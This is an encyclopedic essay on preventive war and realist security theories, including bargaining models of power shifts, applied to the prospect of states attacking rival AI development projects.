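# Preventive War, Technological Arms Races and Realist Theories of Security Competition

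## What preventive war is, and how a new technology could prompt one

A preventive war is one that a state starts because fighting now looks better than facing a stronger rival later, even though the rival is not about to attack. The idea is central to realism, a family of theories holding that states, with no authority above them, compete for security and power. A new technology could prompt such a war because a new weapon can change the relative strength of two states much faster than population or industrial growth can. Since 2024, several writers have applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence. They ask whether a country that seemed close to building an AI system that could overpower everyone else would provoke its rivals to attack the project before it was finished.

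In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy treats preventive war as a strategy in which a state uses military force to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power between itself and another state. The declining state expects its bargaining position to weaken over time. It fears that the rising state will keep adding to its demands, and that war may come anyway, on worse terms. Their immediate dispute, such as one over a border or a trade route, is secondary.

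The rising state does not have to overtake the declining one to prompt a preventive war. Levy argues that a limited shift in power can be enough if it carries the rising state across an important military threshold, and nuclear weapons are the clearest example. He distinguishes such sudden shifts from gradual growth in armies or economies, and says their causes include technological breakthroughs and large arms purchases. Speed may matter too, because a fast shift leaves the declining state little time to arm, find allies or reach a settlement. He listed as unexplored the question of whether governments fear a breakthrough more than, for example, a rival's growing population.

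### Pre-emption, conquest and sabotage

A pre-emptive attack is a first strike by a state that believes its enemy is about to attack. According to *Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo and colleagues, 2006), a state pre-empts because it would rather strike first than second, whereas it wages preventive war because it would rather fight sooner than later.

Leaders need different knowledge to decide on pre-emptive and preventive war. Those considering pre-emption must judge, under great time pressure, whether an enemy's existing forces are preparing to attack or only taking precautions. Those considering prevention usually have longer, but they must forecast weapons that the rival does not yet own, and they tend to infer its intentions from general beliefs about its regime or position rather than from a known war plan. They could also wait and pre-empt later if an attack loomed, so the case for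 preventive war rests on the fear that by then it will be too late.

A state may lawfully use force in self-defence against an armed attack that is truly imminent, but most lawyers regard a preventive attack as illegal unless the UN Security Council authorises it. However, *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, acknowledges that terms such as "pre-emptive self-defence" and "preventive self-defence" "defy crisp definition".

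Governments therefore have a reason to prefer the word "pre-emption", and they use it freely. Washington and London applied it to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Striking First* points out that the word would have fitted only if Iraq had seemed about to attack. Israeli officials used it for their attack on Iran in June 2025. Some writing on AI uses the word in the same way. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) discusses a "preemptive" attack on American data centres and chip plants while the AI system is still unfinished. That attack would be preventive, since nobody in the scenario is about to strike.

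A government may attack at a favourable moment because the victim is weak, or because the victim might interfere with a conquest the government has planned elsewhere. The timing can be the same as in a preventive war, but *Striking First* puts such opportunistic aggression in a separate category because the attacker is not trying to forestall an attack on itself.

How much force an action must involve to count as preventive war is more a matter of choice. Levy reserves the term for forceful military responses to military threats. He distinguishes preventive war from a limited strike, such as Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and lists covert action among the alternatives to it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller uses a deliberately looser definition for attacks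 on AI development. His "preventive attack" includes armed force and associated means such as cyberattacks, but not the tools of normal peaceful competition. The target might be a data centre, a chip factory, a power line, the AI model itself or the people who work on it. The methods range from missile strikes and assassination to sabotage that the victim may struggle to attribute to anyone.

In this wide sense, a preventive attack is any use of force or sabotage meant to stop or delay a rival's growth in power, whether or not it becomes a war. Distinguishing preventive attacks from preventive wars matters for prediction, because someone could reasonably think that covert sabotage of a rival's AI project is likely but a war over it is very unlikely. The two likelihoods are still linked, because a limited strike can grow into a war if the victim retaliates, and an attacker presumably takes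 that into account.

### A clear case and a disputed one

The Six-Day War of 1967 is the standard example of pre-emption. Israel expected a coordinated assault by its neighbours, so it attacked Egypt and then Syria to avert it, devastating the Arab air forces in surprise strikes. The war counts as pre-emptive because Israel believed an attack was coming, whatever it expected of the balance of power in later years. *Striking First* calls it arguably the only unambiguously pre-emptive war in a century, and finds that preventive wars are far more common, though still infrequent.

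Scholars disagree about whether Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 was preventive. *Striking First* classifies it as opportunistic aggression because Japan needed oil before an American embargo crippled its war in China, planned to conquer Southeast Asia to get it, and struck the US fleet to prevent it from interfering. The political scientist Dale Copeland considers the attack preventive. He argues that Japanese leaders foresaw economic and military decline as trade restrictions cut them off from resources, and chose a desperate war as the lesser of two evils. Levy agrees with Copeland, and treats Japan as an important exception to the rule that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals who are pulling further ahead.

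These readings disagree more about what makes a war preventive than about what happened. Japan's war was preventive if fear of decline is enough, but probably not if the attacker must also be forestalling aggression against itself, because the embargo mainly threatened a conquest that Japan had already begun.

Scholars also disagree about how important the preventive motive must be for a war to count as preventive. Some apply the label to any war in which the motive was present. Levy reserves it for wars in which the motive was the primary cause, and is uneasy even then, because wars have several causes. He could think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient, and even where it was necessary, other causes could be necessary too, as in Israel's Sinai War of 1956. Other definitions are broader. Jonathan Renshon counts action against any grave threat to national security, including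 a loss of status, and the historian Paul Schroeder counts force that a state uses to rescue an international order from breakdown. Levy objects that such broad definitions make it harder to identify causes.

One way around this difficulty is to study the motive for preventive war rather than decide which wars count as preventive. An earlier article, Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, treats the motive as a link between a change in power and the outbreak of war. Its strength depends on the decline leaders expect, how inferior they would become, and how probable a later war is. On this account, a new technology could strengthen the motive considerably without producing any war that historians would agree to call preventive.

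### Anarchy, deterrence and the vocabulary of AI

Realists use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority that can enforce agreements between states. Relations under anarchy may still be quite orderly, but a state whose treaty partner cheats has no police to call. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) draw the usual realist inference that when help from others is uncertain, each state relies on its own strength because it needs safety, not because it wants to dominate.

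The steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, a problem realists call the security dilemma. A state may build missile defences only to protect itself, for example, but a neighbour whose missiles can no longer get through loses its own means of deterring an attack.

Deterrence prevents an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. It can work even on an attacker who expects to win. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk the destruction of a major American city to do so. Between nuclear powers, deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. If a surprise attack could destroy all of a state's nuclear weapons, its enemy would have a reason to launch one. States therefore put missiles in submarines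 or on mobile launchers. In 1990 the Soviet Union and the United States jointly declared that they would reduce incentives for a first strike by giving priority to "highly survivable systems".

The debate on AI has added some terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) uses much the same definition. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Hendrycks and colleagues use "strategic monopoly" for nearly the same idea.

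### The argument in five premises

Katzke and Futerman come nearest to setting out in full the argument that leads from a new technology to preventive attack. They did not defend its assumptions. They took them from people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, granted them, and asked what else would follow. In a general form, which could apply to any technology, the argument runs like this:

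1. States put survival first, and nobody protects them.
2. A technology may let a rival disarm or ignore their deterrent.
3. The rival cannot bind itself not to exploit this.
4. An attack now would stop or delay the rival at a bearable cost.
5. Leaders see the danger in time and believe it.

Therefore preventive attack becomes more likely.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. A technology might threaten a state's deterrent when any attack that could save the deterrent would bring unacceptable losses, or leaders might not grasp a project's importance even though a strike could stop it with few losses. The premises also require different kinds of evidence, such as engineering evidence for one and the record of past wars for another.

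The premise about survival comes from realism, whose schools disagree about how much follows from it. Katzke and Futerman use a modest version, defensive realism, in which states act mainly to prevent threats to their survival and do not seek expansion for its own sake. The premise would not hold for a government that cared more about wealth, prestige or a cause than about survival, or for one that could count on a protector.

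A state can disarm a rival's deterrent by finding and destroying the weapons before anyone can fire them, for instance by using sensors to locate submarines. It can ignore weapons that still work if its missile defence is good enough to stop them. Katzke and Futerman add that the leap in military capability would have to be extremely rapid, because if it were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity.

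Suppose the rival promises to leave everyone alone once it has the technology. The promise may be sincere, but the rival would have to keep it when it is strongest, and under anarchy nobody can force it to. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The states would prefer a deal to war, but one of them will have reason to break the deal later. The problem would not arise if the rivals could find a bargain they could check and enforce, such as an agreement not to build the system at all.

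A government deciding whether it could bear the consequences of a limited strike has to guess how likely the victim is to retaliate and how painfully, how much capability the strike would destroy, and how soon the victim could rebuild. If the victim could rebuild within a few years, Levy notes, the benefit may be too temporary to be worth the risk. He quotes Bismarck's verdict that preventive war is "like suicide for fear of death". A cyberattack, however, may have only minor drawbacks for the attacker.

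The premise about leaders can fail because a project stays secret, because it moves too fast, or because ministers ignore the warning. Overestimating the threat matters just as much. Mueller argues, in Kreps and colleagues, that the actual pace of progress towards AGI affects stability less than what decision-makers believe about it. The collection's editors conclude from this that fear of a disarming first strike could provoke preventive action even if such a strike were technically impossible. German leaders in 1914 overestimated how fast Russia was growing. A false belief about the technology can therefore substitute for the second premise.

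Even if all five premises hold, they only make preventive war more likely. A threatened state may have better options, such as finding allies, building up its own forces, or trying to win the race itself. Mueller points out that the leading state could also be the attacker, if it had already built AGI and wanted to preserve its advantage over its competitors.

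## What realist theories predict about states in decline

Realists agree that states must look after their own security, but they disagree about what a state does when it falls behind a rival. Some realist theories predict that the declining state will attack, one predicts that the rising state will, and the best-known theory makes no prediction about either. Anyone who claims that realism predicts preventive war therefore has to specify which theory they mean.

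### Why war recurs

Kenneth Waltz founded structural realism, or neorealism, which explains international politics mainly by anarchy and the number of great powers. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) argues that anarchy, together with states that want at least to survive, is enough to produce arms races, alliances and constant suspicion. Earlier realists such as Hans Morgenthau had blamed much of this on a human lust for power, but Waltz thinks the security dilemma explains it without that assumption.

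Waltz argues that a state can have too little power or too much, because weakness invites attack and great strength prompts other states to arm and ally against it. A declining state should look for ways to restore the balance, but Waltz does not say when it would choose war instead. He compares his theory to a theory of markets, which can explain how competition constrains firms but not what any one firm will decide. Waltz's theory explains why wars keep happening, but he looks for the causes of a particular war in the circumstances of the states that fought it.

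Copeland finds this too modest. In *The Origins of Major War*, he points out that the number of great powers may stay the same for decades, so it cannot explain why a peaceful system goes to war. He argues that relative strength is just as much a feature of the system, and that it does change.

Waltz argues that nuclear weapons do much to keep the peace, although his theory treats them as attributes of individual states. A country can sensibly attack a conventionally armed enemy if it thinks it will probably win, but it would have to be sure of success to attack a nuclear-armed one, because even the possibility of retaliation puts its cities at risk. Once both sides have a second-strike capability, a bigger arsenal makes neither more secure. Waltz concludes that the probability of major war between nuclear states approaches zero. Waltz (2000) later wrote that nuclear weapons change how some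 states provide for their security but leave anarchy in place.

Craig (2025), in *The normative problem of nuclear war*, finds a contradiction in Waltz's realism. If anarchy makes great-power war recur, nuclear-armed states must eventually fight too. Waltz held much the same view in 1959, when he mocked people who had predicted that dynamite or the balloon would make war impossible. His later confidence in nuclear peace relied on the common sense of leaders, which is not part of his theory. The criticism matters for preventive war because a peace that depends on weapons and leaders' judgement can end when either changes, even if the number of great powers stays the same.

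### How much power a state needs

Realists who share Waltz's starting point disagree about how much power a state should want. Defensive realists expect a state's bid for more power to backfire by driving other states to combine against it. Offensive realists think a state can rarely have too much power.

Defensive realists such as Robert Jervis, Charles Glaser and Stephen Van Evera regard some power shifts as much more dangerous than others. Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Glaser emphasised that insecurity makes a rival dangerous, so a state may protect itself through restraint that leaves the rival feeling safe. Van Evera gave decline the most attention. He argued that a state may be tempted to fight early when it sees a window of opportunity closing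 or a window of vulnerability opening, though leaders often exaggerate the size of the window.

These writers think a declining state is most likely to attack when conquest looks easy and the state has run out of safer remedies. It would normally try to strengthen its defences or find allies first. Levy suspects, however, that great powers hesitate to entrust their long-term security to allies, whose loyalties can shift with their domestic politics. An alliance also does not stop the rival's growth.

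John Mearsheimer, the leading offensive realist, argues that a state should gain power at its rivals' expense and, if possible, dominate its region, because it can never be sure what other states intend or who will govern them later. According to Craig, Mearsheimer thinks Waltz cannot explain the great wars of modern history. If states want only to survive and the system punishes aggressors, as Waltz holds, then Napoleon and Hitler were simply reckless, and the structure of the system explains none of their wars.

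Mearsheimer applies offensive realism to China's rise more cautiously than the theory's name suggests. In a 2014 essay for The National Interest, *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, he argues that a rising China would do best to wait, because China's forces would fare badly against the United States and its allies, and a war could damage the economic growth that is making China stronger. China's neighbours, by contrast, have an incentive to provoke crises over disputed territory while China is still relatively weak, because the balance is shifting against them. Mearsheimer rules out preventive war by the United States solely because China has a nuclear deterrent. He also rejects trying to slow China's economy, and prefers containment.

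Craig thinks nuclear weapons are a problem for Mearsheimer's theory, which loses its force if great-power war has become unthinkable because each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike (mutual assured destruction). Yet the essay on China depends on China having a deterrent good enough to prevent an American attack. So an offensive realist and a defensive realist may give the same advice about a nuclear-armed rival, at least while that rival can be sure of retaliating.

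### Hegemons and challengers

Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) centres on how international systems change. A hegemon, the state that dominates a system, arranges rules and territory to suit itself, but its advantage erodes as other states grow faster. The old arrangements then no longer match the distribution of power. The hegemon has more trouble paying for its commitments, while the rising state can change the system more easily than before. Gilpin thinks states have mostly resolved this mismatch through hegemonic war, a general war that decides who will govern the system.

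A declining hegemon can raise more resources or cut its costs. Gilpin says it will prefer to raise resources, but higher taxes and tribute provoke resistance. Innovation would be the best remedy, but it becomes harder as a society ages, because established groups defend their privileges. He calls preventive war the "first and most attractive" way to cut costs, since it removes the challenger while the hegemon still has the military advantage. The hegemon could also expand to a frontier that is cheaper to defend, or retrench by giving up commitments, sharing burdens with allies or appeasing the challenger. Britain retrenched with some success before 1914, when it settled its differences with other powers to concentrate on Germany. But retrenchment reveals weakness and may encourage rivals to press harder. Gilpin judges that leaders who saw a choice between decline and war usually fought.

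Gilpin expects declining states to consider preventive war, but he also expects rising states to force changes as the cost of doing so falls. In *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, Gilpin (1988) leaves open which of them starts the fighting and notes that historians still dispute whether Athens or Sparta began the Peloponnesian War. For him, the critical point came when the Spartans started to believe that time favoured Athens, although Athenian power may already have peaked.

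In A. F. K. Organski's power transition theory, the challenger starts the war. Organski argues that a system with one clearly dominant state is peaceful because that state has an interest in preserving the order and no other state is strong enough to overturn it. When a second state approaches equality and resents how little status and reward the existing order gives it, it goes to war to get more.

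### Why a rising state might wait

Copeland argues that a state has little reason to fight before it has finished rising, because by waiting it could win more easily and with fewer losses. This holds even if it wants prestige rather than security. Mearsheimer reasons in much the same way about China. Copeland adds that declining great powers, not rising ones, brought on both world wars and seven earlier major wars.

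The two camps also dispute how equal the opponents were. Jacek Kugler, Organski's co-author, estimated with William Domke that Germany in 1914 was almost as powerful as Britain, France and Russia combined, which is far from rough equality between two leading states. Organski and Kugler found that the world wars fitted their theory better when they compared alliances, and Woosang Kim found that major wars occurred near equality once he counted allies' strength. Copeland replies that his opponents now accept his main point, that Germany was well ahead of any single rival.

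A rising state may still strike instead of waiting if it expects the declining state to attack first, which would be pre-emption. It may also strike if it expects its rise to end soon, but then it counts as a declining state in Copeland's sense. This overlap makes it hard to test Copeland's theory against Organski's. Germany before 1914 had overtaken Britain and feared that Russia would overtake it, so Organski can count it as a challenger and Copeland can count it as a power facing decline. Knowing who moved first does not help much either, because German leaders, according to Levy, wanted war in 1914 but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

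Copeland still has the better argument when a power shift is large and foreseeable. A state that expects a decisive advantage in a few years has little reason to risk it now, while its rival has good reason to worry.

### Deep and inevitable decline

Copeland calls his account dynamic differentials theory. The differential is the gap in military power between great powers, and it is dynamic because leaders also consider how the gap will change. He assumes that states are rational, want security and cannot be sure of one another's future intentions. From this he concludes that the state most likely to start a major war is a dominant but declining military power, because it still has a chance of winning and expects to lose that chance.

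War becomes more likely when a state's decline looks both deep and inevitable. To judge this, leaders have to consider armed forces, economic power and potential power, meaning resources such as population that a state could later turn into economic strength. A state that has neglected its army but has a larger economy than its rival can recover by spending more. The motive to fight early is much stronger for a state with a superb army but a much smaller economy than its rival, because the rival can outspend it for as long as the competition lasts.

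Copeland also argues that a hard-line policy may slow a state's decline but can set off a spiral into a war that nobody wanted, so leaders weigh the danger of decline against the danger of war. He finds that the state foreseeing decline brought on each of the main crises of the early Cold War. This suggests that a declining nuclear power might provoke a confrontation where an earlier great power would have gone to war.

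### Two great powers or several

Waltz and Copeland disagree about whether a bipolar system, which has two great powers, is safer than a multipolar system, which has several. Waltz thinks the bipolar system is safer. When several powers are roughly equal, each depends on its allies, and they can drag it into war, as he thinks Austria-Hungary dragged Germany in 1914. In a bipolar system, the leader of an alliance can discipline its partners, as the United States did when Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956. Two superpowers also watch each other so closely that they tend to overreact, whereas several powers tend to miscalculate. Waltz considers overreaction the lesser evil because at worst it wastes money and causes limited wars.

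Copeland reaches the opposite conclusion for states in decline. A would-be attacker in a multipolar system needs marked military superiority because it may have to fight a coalition. In a bipolar system it has only one serious opponent, so it may attack when it is merely equal or even somewhat weaker. Levy adds that a declining state in a bipolar system is less likely to find allies to help it deter the rival later. It also has less reason to fear that a costly war will leave it exposed to a third power. Copeland's examples are Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs. Each pair went to war when the two sides were essentially equal.

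Waltz and Copeland could both be right, because they describe different routes to war. Bipolarity may stop allies from dragging great powers into a war and still give a declining power more reason to start one. The Cold War cannot settle whether bipolarity makes war less likely, because bipolarity and nuclear weapons arrived almost together, and Waltz himself doubts that bipolarity alone kept the peace. Copeland's argument is more relevant where a new technology could change relative power quickly, because Waltz's comparison barely covers such shifts.

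### If a rival might break the deterrent

The last column of the table covers a case in which one of two nuclear powers is developing a technology that might deprive the other of its second-strike capability. Most of these theorists did not discuss such a case directly, so the entries are largely inferences from their theories.

| Theory | Who is likelier to attack | What the threatened state does |
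|---|---|---|
| Waltz: structural realism | No prediction | Arms itself and seeks allies |
| Defensive realism | The declining state, if attack is easy and safer remedies fail | Repairs its deterrent |
| Mearsheimer: offensive realism | The declining state, if it can bear the cost | Competes for the same technology and contains the rival |
| Gilpin: hegemonic war | Either | Raises resources first, then considers war or retrenchment |
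| Organski: power transition | The rising challenger | No clear prediction |
| Copeland: dynamic differentials | The declining state, if it is still militarily strong | Risks a crisis, or war if decline looks deep and inevitable |

Timing is a problem for every theory that predicts preventive war, because the threatened state would have to attack before the technology worked, while its rival's nuclear forces were still intact. Richard Betts, whom Levy cites, put the likelihood of preventive war during most of the nuclear age at "close to zero" and thought pre-emption considerably more likely.

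Waltz is optimistic about nuclear weapons, but he thinks states can limit their arsenals only so long as nobody else can launch a disarming first strike. A technology that made such a strike possible would lead states to compare their forces anxiously again, as he associates with conventional weapons. Even then, by Waltz's reasoning, an attacker would not necessarily be tempted to strike, because it would still need high confidence that no warhead would survive. A threatened government that accepted this reasoning could tolerate a good deal of uncertainty about its rival's progress. Waltz offers no guide to what that government would do if it stopped believing that it could retaliate.

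Defensive realists would expect the threatened state to repair its deterrent before considering riskier options. It could hide or disperse its weapons, build more of them or develop countermeasures without starting a war against a nuclear power. This prediction is weaker if the technology advances faster than the state can rebuild its forces, or if its leaders do not know which part of the deterrent is at risk. They might then consider a preventive attack, but would still have to judge whether it could succeed.

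An offensive realist would expect both the rival and the threatened state to want the technology, since few things could increase a state's power more. Mearsheimer's objection to attacking China would apply, because the rival could retaliate as long as the threatened state could not disarm it. Offensive realism therefore gives firmer grounds for predicting a race than an attack. It also gives the threatened state little reason to hope that its rival would show restraint after winning.

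Organski's power transition theory implies that if the dominant state made the breakthrough, the system should become more peaceful because that state's lead would grow. This is odd because it ignores the weaker state's fear of losing its deterrent. If the challenger made the breakthrough and drew level, the theory predicts that the challenger would attack.

Copeland's theory most strongly supports a prediction of preventive attack. The loss of a deterrent would be a deep decline, and in a contest between two great powers even the weaker might strike. Whether the decline was inevitable would depend on whether the threatened state could copy or counter the technology. A country with a large economy and capable scientists might expect to catch up within a few years, and would have less reason to gamble on war than one that expected its rival's lead to be permanent.

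Gilpin came closest to discussing the case directly. In 1988 he observed that each superpower feared the other would make a technological breakthrough and exploit it. He cited the hope and anxiety surrounding the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American missile defense plan. He thought a nation might still start a war for fear that its relative strength would diminish. He also warned that leaders could lose control of a minor conflict, and doubted that states had ever knowingly begun a hegemonic war. A threatened state might use limited force against its rival and end up in a war it never intended.

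### The charge that realism fits any outcome

Critics can fairly ask what evidence would count against realism if one version predicts war and another predicts restraint. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, notes that a declining dominant state should attack its challenger under the strict logic of power politics, yet power shifts have only sometimes led to war. He explains the difference by regime type, arguing that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war, whereas no democracy has ever started one. Levy thinks this claim is too strong, but finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained. If either is right, realists need a cause that structural realism leaves out.

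The objection is most serious when the same theory seems to allow both outcomes. Mearsheimer holds that states seek power at their rivals' expense, but he dismisses preventive war against China because China could retaliate. That prediction comes from his estimate of the damage from retaliation, and his theory of what states want adds little to it. Gilpin admits a similar weakness in his own theory. He says that it cannot predict when a hegemonic war will occur or who will start it, and that it does not meet the scientific standard of falsifiability. In his view, like the theory of evolution, it helps explain what has already happened, and he wants scholars to combine it with psychology and theories of how people weigh risks and benefits.

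Realists can reply that the same power shift should produce different behaviour when the costs of war differ. A theory that predicted war after every power shift would be definite but wrong. This defence works only if analysts specify the costs and perceptions before looking at the outcome. If they see that a state did not fight and conclude that war must have looked too costly, no case could refute the theory.

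Dong Sun Lee's study of fourteen power shifts among great powers over two centuries is an example of how to specify the costs. Lee argues that the probability of war depends mainly on the declining state's military strategy. A manoeuvre strategy aims to paralyse the enemy with rapid blows and win quickly with few losses. An attrition strategy wears the enemy down in long fighting with heavy losses. Historians can check a claim of this kind because they can often establish what a state planned without knowing whether it went on to fight.

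Perceptions are harder to measure. Levy says that leaders' attitudes to risk are difficult to measure even in a single historical case. Their beliefs about an unfinished technology are probably at least as hard to measure. Levy cites psychological research finding that people accept more risk when they face losses, which suggests that the leaders of a declining state may take greater risks. However, the strategist Bernard Brodie thought it uncharacteristic of politicians to risk everything now for a speculative benefit in the distant future. They bear the political consequences of a war fought now, but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors.

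James Fearon raised another objection to older accounts of preventive war, which would apply even if realists specified all the losses and perceptions exactly. Fear of decline does not by itself explain why a declining state and a rising state fail to reach a settlement. War harms both, so they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

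## Why a shift in power can make bargaining fail

Fearon (1995) writes in *Rationalist explanations for war* that the central puzzle about war is that wars are costly but keep happening. He argues that the usual realist accounts do not address this puzzle.

Waltz argued that wars occur because, under anarchy, nothing prevents them. Fearon replies that a state free to use force still suffers losses when it does, and anarchy alone does not explain why it would refuse a settlement that avoids them. He raises the same objection to explanations based on decline. A rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer enough concessions, now and in later years, to make the declining state prefer peace. And if both sides will still prefer a deal to war after the power shift, it is unclear why the declining state should expect an attack then.

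### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Fearon's basic model has two states, A and B, that dispute something they can divide, such as territory. The whole of it is worth 1, and A's share is x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, B wins everything with probability 1 − p, and they pay costs of c_A and c_B. For states that neither seek nor avoid risk, the argument has three steps:

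1. A expects p − c_A from a war, so it prefers any share larger than that.
2. B expects 1 − p − c_B from a war, so it prefers any deal that gives A less than p + c_B.
3. Both states therefore prefer any x between p − c_A and p + c_B to war.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so if war costs either side anything, both prefer some deal to fighting.

Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight instead, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If one of them grows stronger and would win four fights out of five, fighting is worth $60 to the stronger person and nothing to the weaker. The weaker person has to accept worse terms, but both still prefer any split that gives the stronger person between $60 and $100. A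 change in strength moves this bargaining range without closing it, so decline alone does not explain war.

In the model, the costs of war are relative to the value of winning. They can therefore be very high for a small war over a worthless island and fairly low for a terrible war over something vital.

Even so, rational states can fail to agree on a settlement within the range because each has private information about its own strength and resolve, and reasons to mislead the other. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan could not easily correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how it planned to win would have helped them prepare.

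States can also fail to agree when they understand each other perfectly, because of a commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that scholars have relied too much on private information to explain war. Britain was uncertain about Hitler's aims throughout the 1930s and made a series of concessions in the hope of satisfying him. But it went to war after it had become more certain of what he wanted and had decided that it would rather fight than concede it. If ignorance had been the main obstacle to a settlement, learning more should have made war less likely.

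### When it pays to strike first

Pre-emptive attack is the simplest case of a commitment problem. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone.

Let p_f be A's chance of winning if it attacks first, and p_s its chance if B attacks first. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least p_f − c_A. B will keep it only if A's share is no more than p_s + c_B. No share satisfies both of them if

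p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B.

No peaceful division can last if the gain from striking first is greater than the combined costs of war. For example, suppose state A would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first and 0.3 if state B did, and war would cost each side 0.1 of the stake. A would need at least 0.6 of the stake to refrain from attacking, but B would attack if A had more than 0.4. If war cost each side 0.25 instead, any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 would keep the peace.

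The inequality applies only if striking first improves a state's odds of winning. If attackers only suffer lower costs than defenders, the bargaining range narrows, but this commitment problem does not arise. Fearon also doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first in July 1914, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages leave less room for a deal, which makes other obstacles to agreement more dangerous.

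### Why the rising state's promise fails

A model of preventive war has to cover more than one period. In Fearon's model, two states divide a new stake of 1 in each of infinitely many periods. In each period A, the rising state, makes a demand, and B, the declining state, accepts it or fights. The winner of a war takes the whole stake in that and every later period. A's chance of winning is p_1 in the first period and p_2, which is higher, in every period after that. Both states value a payoff in the next period at a fraction δ of the same payoff now.

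The model is easiest to solve backwards. From the second period on, A will demand as much as B would rather concede than fight over, which comes to p_2 + c_B(1 − δ) in each period. B can foresee this. The most that A can do to prevent war in the first period is to let B have the whole stake for that period. B attacks if even this is not enough, which happens if

δp_2 − p_1 > c_B(1 − δ)².

The left side is roughly the increase in A's chance of winning, and the right side depends on B's cost of war. If δ is 0.9 and a war would cost B the entire stake for two periods, the right side is 0.02, so a rise in A's chance of winning from 0.10 to 0.14 would be enough to cause a war. The right side can be this small because A makes all the demands. Once A is stronger, it will demand more because B is reluctant to fight, so B saves little by avoiding war now.

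The declining state in this model "fears the peace it will have to accept", as Fearon puts it. It does not expect the rising state to attack it later. His example is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have gained great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil, but it would not have invaded the United States.

Bargaining can fail even if the declining state does not think its rival is greedy or hostile, and even if each side knows what the other wants and that the other would like to avoid a war. The rising state will ask for more simply because it will be able to get more. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a different problem, in which a state might prefer not to exploit a decisive strategic advantage but has to convince its rival of this before the rival attacks.

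The declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could commit itself to fight later rather than accept larger demands, its bargaining position would not weaken, and it would not need to fight now. But both states know that it would rather give way when the time came.

Fearon applies the model cautiously to 1914. German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Austria could not have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. However, German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon concludes that the fear of decline made German leaders much more willing to risk war but probably did not cause it on its own.

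### Why size and speed matter

Powell states the problem more generally. To prevent an attack, the rising state must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could get by fighting now. It can hand over everything in the current period, but it would break any promise that later left it with less than it could then get by fighting. War follows if the most it can credibly offer is too little. Powell shows that this happens when the power shift from one period to the next is larger than the surplus the states would save by not fighting.

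The condition becomes simple for very patient states if war destroys a fraction d of the stake in every period. Let Δ be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. The declining state attacks if

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys a tenth of the stake, bargaining fails when the rising state's probability of winning increases by more than about 0.11. If war destroys a fifth, the increase must be more than 0.25. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, since a probability cannot rise by more than 1. These thresholds are higher than Fearon's because Powell lets the declining state make the offers, so it gives the rising state only what that state could win by fighting and keeps the rest.

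A slower shift in power gives the rising state more time to make concessions that can prevent war. Suppose war destroys a fifth of the stake, δ is 0.9, and the rising state's chance of winning increases from 0.1 to 0.8. If the increase happens in a single period, Powell's condition holds and no credible offer prevents war. If it happens in even steps over ten periods, the rising state can concede enough along the way to keep the peace.

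A slow shift can also be dangerous. If the same increase takes five periods, no single step meets Powell's condition, but the declining state would still do better to attack at the start than to receive the whole stake for five periods and little afterwards. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2015) shows more generally that a slow but persistent shift can cause preventive war, and that the war may come only after a delay. This result brings the bargaining models closer to power transition theory, which concentrates on growth over decades. It also means that a government cannot rule out danger just because its rival gained little this year.

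Powell thinks the same mechanism explains pre-emptive attack. A state that chooses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is a sudden shift in power. If striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by 2f, patient states cannot keep the peace when 2f(1 − d) > d. This is the condition for preventive war with 2f in place of Δ.

Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny Finnish islands that Stalin apparently considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press them for more, and the two countries went to war. Fearon later found, in a 1996 paper that Powell extends, that concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the odds of victory only slightly. They can lead to war when a small concession changes those odds abruptly, as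 the loss of a mountain pass might. A weapon that becomes decisive as soon as it works, but is useless before then, would cause a similar jump, and its developer could not easily spread the gain over many small steps.

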